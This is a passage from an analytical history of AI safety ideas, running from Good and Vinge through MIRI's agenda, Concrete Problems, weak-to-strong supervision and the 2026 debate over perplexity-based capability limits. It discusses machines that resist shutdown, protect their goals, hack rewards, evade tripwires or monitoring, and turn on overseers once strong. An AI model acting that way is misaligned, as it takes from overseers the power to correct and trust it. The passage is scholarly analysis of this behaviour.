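Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, is the best-documented link. In his essay *Staring into the Singularity*, first posted in 1996 when he was a teenager, he quotes Vinge and asks what will happen once AI systems do the research that makes computers faster. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its stated purpose, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The official mission therefore included both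 Good's feedback process and his recommendation to build the machine, which the founders at first meant to do themselves. The mission changed in 2007, and the institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned to the dangers of machines that others might build.

Good had said only that one machine would come first. In Yudkowsky's "default scenario", which Burden et al. quote, the first self-modifying AI to surpass humans would also have "nearly absolute physical power over our world" as a direct result of how fast it could improve itself.

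Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, brought the subject into a university. His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) drew on Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. In 2003 he published the thought experiment of a machine that turns the world into paperclips because making them is its only goal, and in 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. *Superintelligence* (2014) quotes Good's 1965 passage in its first chapter. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and most newcomers came to learn the argument from it.

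A strong line of influence runs from Turing through Good to Vinge, and then to Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Wiener has no comparable place in it, and seems to have joined the canon after AI safety research had begun. *Timeline of AI safety* records that Jonah Sinick remarked in 2013 on how closely Wiener's 1960 article resembles Yudkowsky's thinking. Yudkowsky had by then been writing about machine goals for more than a decade, and if the resemblance was still worth pointing out, most of his readers probably didn't know about it. In 2016 Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe credited Wiener with having stated the problem clearly in 1960.

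The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the risks of AGI at length in *Catastrophe* (2004), and MIRI's staff later judged his analysis to be independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He may still have drawn on Good and Vinge, whose ideas were available in popular books. Posner worried that machines would become self-aware, reconsider their goals and refuse to take orders from "a dumber species", whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared machines that would keep the goals they had. A thoughtful outsider could therefore reach the general worry without expecting a machine's goals to stay fixed.

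### The argument as it stood in 2014

The short argument for existential risk that Burden et al. draw from the literature up to *Superintelligence* has two premises:

1. Discontinuous progress will produce a generally capable, goal-directed superintelligence able to dominate the world.
2. Almost any goal it might have would lead to catastrophe, because of instrumental convergence.

The conclusion is that building such an AI will end in catastrophe unless people design it very carefully.

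Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will seek similar means, such as resources and survival. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had proposed a version of it in 2008. Whatever its goal, a system cannot achieve it after being switched off, and can usually achieve more of it with more resources. Omohundro supplied the motive missing from Good's story of the operators. Bostrom added the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, to counter the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would realize that paperclips do not matter.

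The first premise comes from Good and Vinge, and Yudkowsky added the part about dominance. The second mostly took shape after 2000, when writers on AI risk began to model machines as rational agents that maximise expected value. Burden et al. point out that these writers were following a general trend in AI research. The idea of a goal-directed agent therefore owes at least as much to the AI research and decision theory of the time as to anything written before 1970.

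Burden et al. report an objection by the researcher Ben Garfinkel to the step from the second premise to the conclusion. Most possible aeroplane designs leave at least one window open, since only one combination has them all closed. This does not make aeroplanes likely to fly with open windows, because engineers do not pick designs at random. Similarly, we can infer little about the goals developers will produce from the fact that most possible goals are dangerous. The argument also requires the claim that developers cannot reliably select safe goals. Supporters had reasons to believe this, but those reasons concern training methods and engineering practice and cannot be derived from the range of possible goals.

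### MIRI's agenda, item by item

In December 2014, MIRI published a list of problems that followed from this argument (announced in *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals, and how to make the agent cooperate when its programmers correct their mistakes. They divided the work into six topics.

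The first topic, realistic world models, comes from mathematics. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that receives an environment's output one bit at a time and favours the simplest program that would produce those bits. Marcus Hutter extended the idea in 2000 to an agent that also acts and receives rewards. Both assumed that the system is outside the world it models. A real machine is part of its world, and its model may be wrong about what the world contains. For example, if programmers ask for more diamond and define diamond by its atoms, the machine must still be able to identify diamond after it adopts a physics in which atoms are not basic.

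Soares and Fallenstein trace the philosophical roots of decision theory to Pascal. Their example is a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. A program using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and chooses betrayal, even though the copy will make the same move. Wei Dai, who also put a copy of the Extropians archive online, proposed one remedy. The literature on logical uncertainty, the third topic, goes back to the logician Jerzy Łoś in 1955. It concerns reasoners that know all the rules of a system but cannot work out all the consequences, like a person who has the complete plans of a complicated machine but cannot tell where a ball will drop out.

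Unlike these three topics, the fourth takes its content from a forecast about machines. Soares and Fallenstein expected that people would build a generally intelligent system that would go on to create a superintelligence, so the outcome would depend entirely on how well the first system reasoned about its successor. The first system could not check in advance everything its successor would do, because a successor that predictable would be no smarter. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had named this the "Vingean principle" in 2013, after Vinge, who had emphasized how hard it is for people to predict machines smarter than themselves. Reasoning that respects the principle is called Vingean reflection. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* illustrates it with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers could not foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they understood its search well enough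 to believe that it was trying to win.

A machine might seek similar confidence through proof. It would reason that its own reasoning is sound and that its successor thinks the same way, so the successor's reasoning must be sound too. This argument fails because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem adds that if such a system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it already proves P. A system that trusted all its own proofs in this way would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. An agent that insists on proof can fully trust only successors that use a weaker logic than its own, even though they are meant to be improvements. Soares and Fallenstein called this the Löbian obstacle. They conceded that practical agents would not rely on formal proof alone, but noted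 that similar obstacles had appeared in early probabilistic versions of the problem.

The stated reason for this work was the one Good had given. In the abstract of a companion paper, which appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares wrote that agents able to improve themselves might far surpass human intelligence, and that this made it vital to align the result of an "intelligence explosion" with human interests.

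The fifth topic, error tolerance, centres on corrigibility, the willingness of a system to let its makers correct it. Burden et al. explain the difficulty with a shutdown button. A machine that values being shut down too little will resist it, and one that values it too much will provoke its overseers into pressing the button. A machine that values being shut down and staying on equally has a reason to gamble, forcing a shutdown whenever the gamble goes badly. Turing and Good had both discussed switching machines off, but Soares and Fallenstein cited Omohundro and Bostrom for the machine's incentive to resist.

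Value learning, the last topic, is Wiener's problem in a new form. Nobody can write out everything people want, so the machine must learn it. But training examples may mislead it. For example, a system that has seen many happy people labelled "good" may infer that people value human-shaped objects that look happy. The sources for this topic are Bostrom, Yudkowsky and inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learning technique in which a program infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Andrew Ng and Russell had published algorithms for it in 2000.

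Good's claim influenced the choice of problems on the list as well as the work on Vingean reflection. Soares and Fallenstein cited his 1965 paper for the idea that self-improvement might create a feedback loop, and wrote that "with this in mind" they had to concentrate on research that people could not safely delegate to machines. Corrigibility qualified because nobody should ask a machine with an incentive to deceive people to design its own correction, but computer vision did not, since almost any capable machine would have an incentive to improve its own vision.

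A revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), moves the passage about Good to a footnote but keeps the rule about delegation in the main text. The rule now rests on the expectation that AI systems will take over much of the work of computer scientists, which is part of Good's argument but does not require an intelligence explosion.

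The forecast also affected the choice of research method. Soares and Fallenstein wanted theory before experiment because, they argued, tests cannot establish how a machine more intelligent than its testers will behave outside the test. They compared their position to that of computer chess before Claude Shannon. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because one move does not necessarily follow from another. Shannon's 1950 account of searching a tree of possible moves gave engineers a clear idea of what a chess program should approximate, and MIRI hoped to do the same for intelligence in general. Someone who expected many rounds of trial and error with weaker systems would have had less reason to start with theory.

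### *Concrete Problems* and its sources

Eighteen months later, Amodei and five colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a very different agenda. Olah (2016) introduced it in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complaining that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". The agenda dealt with accidents, meaning unintended harm from poorly designed machine learning systems, and its running example was a robot that cleans an office. Amodei and colleagues mentioned the risk of a superintelligence with a badly specified objective, but held that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively.

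They listed five problems:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because cleaning is faster that way.
- Reward hacking: paid for seeing no mess, the robot closes its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: the robot must learn which objects to throw away although people can seldom check its choices.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try out mopping strategies without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
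- Distributional shift: habits learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

The last two have a substantial history within machine learning, which Amodei and colleagues reviewed at length. They reported much less earlier work on side effects and reward hacking, some of it from engineering and economics. Advertising systems that show popular adverts in larger type make those adverts still more popular, and Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. In an example similar to Wiener's bottle factory, a robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies, on the assumption that this reflects how much it cleans, might pour bleach down the drain.

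"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, draws on some earlier work from the superintelligence debate. It credits the informal discussion of "low impact agents", and Soares and Fallenstein had already asked how to give a machine a reason to have little effect on the world. Reward hacking generalises "wireheading", in which an agent tampers with the source of its own reward. If a person supplies that reward, the agent may have a reason to coerce or harm them. The paper suggests several remedies, including a tripwire, which is a weakness introduced deliberately so that an agent is caught if it exploits it. But a sufficiently capable agent might see through the tripwire and avoid it while continuing to do less obvious harm. This is a milder version of Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well while weak and acts against its overseers once it is strong enough.

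Both agendas cite the same experiment. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein saw the result as a small preview of how a superintelligence might use unexpected resources. Amodei and colleagues treated it as one of many cases showing that reward hacking is a general problem in existing systems.

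People also connected the two groups. Paul Christiano, one of the six authors, wrote a technical report on logical uncertainty for MIRI in 2014. The section on scalable oversight draws heavily on an informal essay that one of the six published on a website about AI control. The section proposes that an agent learn from a few time-consuming human evaluations and many approximations that are easier to obtain, which researchers could test on Atari games.

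*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and holds that *Concrete Problems* "operationalized" their concerns. That fairly describes side effects and much of reward hacking, but not safe exploration or distributional shift, which researchers had already studied for other reasons. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a forum post based on a table of 323 events, also rejects the simple account in which philosophers gave the warning and engineers followed. But its table starts in 2005, after Good's claim had reached the Singularity Institute through Vinge.

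Influence also went in the opposite direction. Taylor (2016) set out eight research areas for advanced machine learning systems, organised around two categories from MIRI's 2014 agenda, value specification and error tolerance. The wider machine learning community was already taking an interest in many of these areas.

### The two agendas against the four tests

| Early claim and later work | Citation | Transmission | Premise | Difference |
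|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and Vinge on machines that build smarter machines; Vingean reflection | Yes, in the name itself | Yes, through Yudkowsky | Yes, at any speed | Very probably |
| Good on the intelligence explosion; MIRI's choice of topics | Yes, later in a footnote | Yes | Only in part | Probably |
| Turing and Good on switching machines off; corrigibility | Not for this point | Plausible | No, Omohundro's argument is enough | Unclear |
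| Wiener on the machine's purpose; value learning | Not for this point | Little sign of it before 2013 | The same proposition, argued afresh | Unlikely |
| The superintelligence debate; *Concrete Problems* | Mentioned and set aside | Yes, through shared people and ideas | No | In timing and grouping |

Vingean reflection is the clearest case of an old claim shaping research. Yudkowsky was quoting Vinge in 1996, long before the technical work, and the problem arises only if machines will someday design machines smarter than themselves. This is stronger evidence than the name, since scientists often name things after people as a courtesy. Logicians had known the theorems of Gödel and Löb for decades without treating them as a safety problem, and in 2013 probably only researchers who took Vinge's claim seriously would have done so.

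The claims had changed by the time MIRI took them up. Vinge had said that people cannot predict a smarter machine, while MIRI asked how one machine can trust another. Good had expected the first ultraintelligent machine to tell people how to keep it under control, but MIRI chose its topics on the assumption that relying on the machine for this would be unsafe.

By the premise test, *Concrete Problems* does not depend on claims about superintelligence, because an office robot can break a vase even if superintelligence is impossible. The difference test is harder to apply. The growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, would sooner or later have forced engineers to deal with badly chosen rewards. Yet Burden et al. describe the attention *Superintelligence* drew, together with the success of deep learning, as a rallying cry for talent and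 money. Musk, who had praised the book, backed the founding of OpenAI in 2015, and one of the paper's six authors worked there. Without the older debate, researchers would probably have studied the same five problems somewhat later and in separate literatures. They might not have called them AI safety, a label that Amodei and colleagues took from "public discussions" of accident risk.

### How newcomers learned the ideas

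After 2016 far more people entered the field than could have come through a mailing list. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how the ideas reach them in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They call the group an "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and methods of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography, though the researchers describe it as an analysis of four sites: online community-building through forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

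Ahmed described the work in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink. In 2022, the team started with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, and asked who was doing AI safety work. Most of these people had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics or statistics, and some had studied physics or philosophy. They often started with blogs and a short list of books, including *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Researchers posted results on web forums without peer review, and others soon built on them. Philanthropists and technology billionaires paid for much of the work. Career advice matters in such a system because it can lead a student from a reading group to a job at an AI company, studying the problems that the books describe.

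The choice of starting point probably affected the findings. Bankman-Fried's fund supported causes linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. A sample drawn from its grants will contain many people who came to AI through those movements and few who came through other routes, such as research on robust image recognition. It may therefore make the field look more uniform than it is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote the study's statement that practitioners are generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events" as evidence of how the field sees itself, but *Concrete Problems* fits that description only loosely.

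In the community that Ahmed's team studied, the reading list helps explain how a framing assumption can persist without its original reasons. A student who begins with *Superintelligence* learns Bostrom's version of Good's intelligence explosion, which is already combined with a fixed goal and a machine powerful enough to dominate the world. That argument doesn't include Good's hope that the machine would save humanity or Turing's many machines in conversation, and the student has no particular reason to look for them.

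## Intelligence as a single scale on which machines pass humans

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a drawing, used earlier by Yudkowsky, of a line on which the village idiot and Einstein stand almost side by side. It implies that a machine that reaches the village idiot's level will soon pass Einstein's. The drawing presupposes that intelligence is one quantity, that machines move up the line as they improve, and that a machine above people on the line is better than them at everything. Good had already included the last assumption in his definition of the ultraintelligent machine.

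People often confuse this single-scale claim with two weaker ones. The task-by-task claim is that machines will beat people at each intellectual task separately, in no fixed order and perhaps decades apart. If so, there would be no single moment when machines pass humans, and "human-level AI" would not refer to a point in time. The power claim is that machines will beat people at the tasks that give control over the world, such as breaking into computers, designing weapons, persuading voters or doing AI research, even if they remain worse at others, such as writing novels.

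The case for catastrophe depends only on the power claim, but the single-scale claim changes what researchers prepare for. If it is true, people lose the ability to check a machine's work at about the same time for all tasks. If only the task-by-task claim is true, they may lose that ability for long computer programs years before they lose it for business letters.

### Three objections

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly rejected the idea of a single scale, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions and that different minds combine them differently. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, and a pocket calculator does long division better than any mathematician. Nobody concludes that either is smarter than a person, because there is no agreed way to add up the dimensions. Kelly inferred that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.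 He also expected design trade-offs to prevent any mind from being the best in every respect.

Kelly's premise is sound, but his conclusion goes too far. A machine that did better than every person on each dimension would be smarter however one weighted them. Trade-offs between abilities make such a machine harder to build but don't rule it out, because a data centre has far more energy and memory to divide among them than a brain has. Kelly's argument is stronger against the idea that machines pass humans at a single point. A forecast of the year in which AI reaches human level can't be right or wrong unless it specifies a list of tasks.

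The philosopher Stephen Cave raised a historical objection in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020). European writers used supposed differences in intelligence to justify the rule of men over women and of colonisers over the colonised, and supporters of eugenics took up early intelligence tests. Cave suggests that this history still affects the debate about AI, because people who have learned to associate intelligence with the right to rule will readily expect a more intelligent machine to rule them.

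This ugly history is a reason to distrust the feeling that superior intelligence obviously brings dominance, though it doesn't refute the idea of a single scale. The claim that intelligence brings dominance needs its own argument. Instrumental convergence is only part of that argument, because it explains why a machine might seek power but not how it would get it.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet and object to treating it as "a separate species". Their central question is whether capability brings power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They think power is what matters and that more capability does not automatically bring more of it. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the essay, identifies this as their main disagreement with people who expect superintelligence. Those people treat a more capable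 model as a more powerful one, so they concentrate on keeping control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor instead look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but argues that this does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. Another forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, cites an interview in which Narayanan described a foreseeable future where chief executives could hand most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. A company that did this would be giving capable AI systems power they had not seized, much as Cade imagined governments doing in 1966. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capable AI systems gain power through institutions, but institutions may give it to them willingly.

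### Uneven abilities and correlated scores

The models of late 2026 are uneven in ways that a single scale does not allow for. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog post from November, quotes the developer Theo Browne's complaint about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Browne found that on long tasks the model manages many subagents (AI workers that each handle part of a job) "pretty well". But when he asked for a new level of the video game *Outer Wilds*, it stopped after two hours to ask him which of two cryptically named files one of its reviewers would write to. A person able to manage that many workers would know that Browne couldn't answer that question.

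The research group Epoch AI found that the rate of improvement is uneven too. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures of progress. Three of them sped up when reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, arrived in 2024. The exception was WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests this is because companies have concentrated reinforcement learning on other kinds of task. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it may have missed a change.

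This supports Kelly's view that ability has several dimensions, but it does not make the power machines could gain less worrying. AI research consists largely of programming and mathematics, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities it needs are also getting harder to measure. Persuasion and political judgement also confer power, but nobody can grade them automatically, so the same kind of training may improve them more slowly.

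Although models' abilities are uneven, a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a forum essay on measurement, compares this to people's scores on mental tests, which are also correlated. Psychologists summarise those scores in a single number, IQ. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* does much the same for models, and Epoch AI describes it as "a single capability scale for comparing models over time".

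The index rests on a formula from the theory of testing:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

C stands for the model's capability, D for the benchmark's difficulty, and α for how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. On a benchmark with α = 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent, a model two units above it scores 88 percent, and a model one unit below it scores 27 percent. From the scores of 88 and 27 percent alone, one can work out that the two models are three units apart. Epoch does this for many models and benchmarks at once, choosing the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores.

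The resulting order of models is fairly robust, but the distances between them are not. The scale's zero and unit are conventions. GPT-5 scored 2.7 until Epoch changed the scale, and now scores 150, so a model that scores 150 is not necessarily 50% more capable than one that scores 100. The size of each gap also depends on the choice of σ, and other curves fit the data about as well. People design benchmarks to distinguish between current models, so the index might rise steadily even if progress in the underlying ability were speeding up or slowing down.

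The correlation between benchmark scores is nevertheless the best evidence for something like a general scale, and Kelly's argument does not account for it. The correlation shows that a stronger model is usually stronger in many ways at once, but not that it is ahead of people at everything.

### Supervising a system smarter than its supervisor

The idea of a single scale of intelligence led researchers to work on the problem of how people could supervise a machine that ranked above them. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and gave the team four years to solve the problem.

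The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), appeared that December. Companies train chatbots largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works if the raters can recognise a good answer, but Burns and colleagues pointed out that nobody could reliably judge a million lines of complicated code from a superhuman assistant. Since they had no superhuman model to test, they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman model.

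The experiment had three steps. The researchers trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained the large model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

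(weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling − weak performance)

If the small model scores 60 percent, the large model scores 70 percent after learning from it, and the ceiling is 80 percent, the large model has recovered half the gap. If the large model had merely copied the small model's mistakes, it would have scored 60 percent and recovered none of the gap.

On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was only as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. With an extra training term that encouraged confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80 percent. Burns and colleagues reasoned that the large model already had the ability to do the tasks, so the supervisor only had to bring it out. The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how companies train assistants. None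 of the methods worked consistently across all the tasks.

Burns and colleagues also described two ways in which their setup may be too easy. First, GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well, whereas no text shows superhuman performance. Second, a future model may learn to predict people well enough to reproduce its supervisors' errors, while GPT-4 was less likely to be good at imitating a small model.

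The experiment also differs from human supervision in placing the supervisor and the machine on a single scale. All the models came from one family with the same general design and training text, and they differed mainly in how much computing went into them, so the weaker model was weaker across the board. Human supervisors may be unable to check a million lines of code and still know better than the machine what they wanted the program for, an advantage the experiment leaves out.

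Some later work treats ability as less uniform. The overview *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) lists as an open question whether several specialised weaker models could together supervise a stronger one. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained a classifier to identify the questions that the strong model can answer by itself. For those questions, they used the strong model's own answers instead of the weak supervisor's. The method outperformed competing methods on three benchmarks. Lang, Huang and Li still assume that future models will surpass humans.

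OpenAI closed the Superalignment team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had left. The problem of supervising AI whose work people cannot easily check does not depend on a single scale of intelligence, because a system could write a program too long to check even if it were bad at everything else. *Concrete Problems* had already used an office robot to illustrate this problem, which it called scalable oversight. The expectation of superintelligence affected how much funding the work received and when. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power, and a company seems unlikely to promise that much for supervising office robots.

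The safety policies that AI companies adopted in the same period relied on the power claim instead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2023) rated each model separately on cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and restricted the release or further development of models with high ratings. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) required stricter protections for models with particular dangerous abilities. A model can cross one of these capability thresholds without being generally smarter than people.

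### A speed limit measured in perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits that do refer to intelligence in general. Their *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Wiener had a similar worry about the clever Greek slave.

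Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair about enforcement, but Downes overlooked one definite condition in the proposal, that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

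They used perplexity as the yardstick, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually come next in a document. The geometric mean of these probabilities is the cube root of their product, 1/64, which is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that mean, so here it is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each of the three words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, which is 1.39 for the weaker model and 0.69 for the better one. Real models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words.

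OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argued that most AI techniques, though they look separate, harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. This is a modern version of the single scale, with intelligence expressed as a number.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI published the scores of 13 of its models on part of its own code that it had kept out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability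 that a model gave to the correct token rose from 37 to 40 to 47 percent, a modest gain in prediction that accompanied a large gain in mathematics.

That makes a limit difficult to set. The forum essay on measurement likens prediction to human reaction time, which correlates with intelligence, but not linearly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but someone who set a limit at 0.70 would not know in advance which abilities it allowed. Mowshowitz, who supports publishing the scores, adds that they are hard to compare across companies, which divide text into tokens differently and test on different data.

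Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes the drawbacks in detail.

The main one is that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. The loss figures below come from a Chinese commentary, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026). The last column applies an imaginary rule that blocks any model with a loss below 0.89.

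| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score | Result of a limit at 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Blocked |

The rule would block GPT-4.5 and allow the more capable o3.

Kaplan also objected that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, evading the limit while giving up almost nothing. Finally, he worried that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica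 (2026) notes that Kaplan's reply also raised the possibility that companies held back by a limit would use the time to find better ways of training.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of the gap that Kaplan had identified. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, scores on the Epoch index rose at 52 percent of the overall pace when perplexity stayed the same (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially under a cap, when companies would have no other way to improve and would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Even a halving may therefore be optimistic.

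Kaplan's main objection compares one single-score measure with another, since Anthropic's index also reduces a model to one number. The two measures rank GPT-4.5 and o3 in opposite orders, which could not happen if intelligence were one quantity and both measured it well. A perplexity score also does not show how models compare with people, although Altman and Brockman want limits "relative to people".

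The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. According to Kaplan himself, Pachocki proposed limits based on loss together with other measurements. Kaplan wants to add measurements of a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Evading monitoring and speeding up research are particular abilities that bring power, like those in the safety policies of 2023. OpenAI's condition that people must still be able to monitor the models also concerns particular abilities and would need its own tests.

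## A machine that pursues a fixed goal

The second framing assumption is that an advanced AI has a final goal, which it pursues as an end in itself, and chooses whatever action best serves that goal. It also keeps the goal when its makers want to change it. Such a machine has a reason to oppose its makers whenever their wishes differ from its goal. A machine without a lasting goal might still do great harm, for instance by carrying out a bad instruction, but it would have no standing reason to hide its faults or stop people from repairing it.

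The fixed-goal assumption describes a machine that keeps one goal across all its tasks and defends it. A chess program, by contrast, pursues its goal only until the game ends. Much of the evidence about AI systems shows only that they pursue goals within a task, which is far less than the assumption requires.

### From Wiener's purpose to a utility function

In Wiener's 1960 article, the "purpose put into the machine" was fixed because the machine worked too fast for people to correct it in time. Nothing in his examples made the machine resist correction. Later writers added that idea, using a theory from economics.

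In 1944 John von Neumann, who would soon lecture on automata that build automata, published a theory of choice under uncertainty with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They showed that if an agent's preferences among gambles are consistent in certain ways, one can assign a number, called a utility, to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the highest expected utility:

expected utility = sum of (probability of each outcome × utility of that outcome)

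A gamble with a 50 percent chance of an outcome worth 10, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 5, so the agent would prefer a guaranteed outcome worth 6. The theorem doesn't restrict what the agent cares about.

Stephen Omohundro applied this theory to machines. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. The example in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, is a robot that plays chess. Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever its goal or technology. He said a chess robot of this kind will "behave like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It will try to stop people from unplugging it, because it could then play no more chess. It will also try to acquire energy and matter, which help with almost any goal,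 and it will have no particular reason to care whom it hurts in the process.

Omohundro also gave a reason to expect machines to become maximisers of this kind. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in circles without ending up better off by their own standards. Competition in markets and in nature removes such inconsistencies only when a rival exploits them. A machine able to inspect its own design would look for all of them in advance and become a rational economic agent. It would then protect its utility function, because any change to it would redirect everything the machine did afterwards. For example, a machine that valued books would destroy them if someone changed its utility function to favour burning them.

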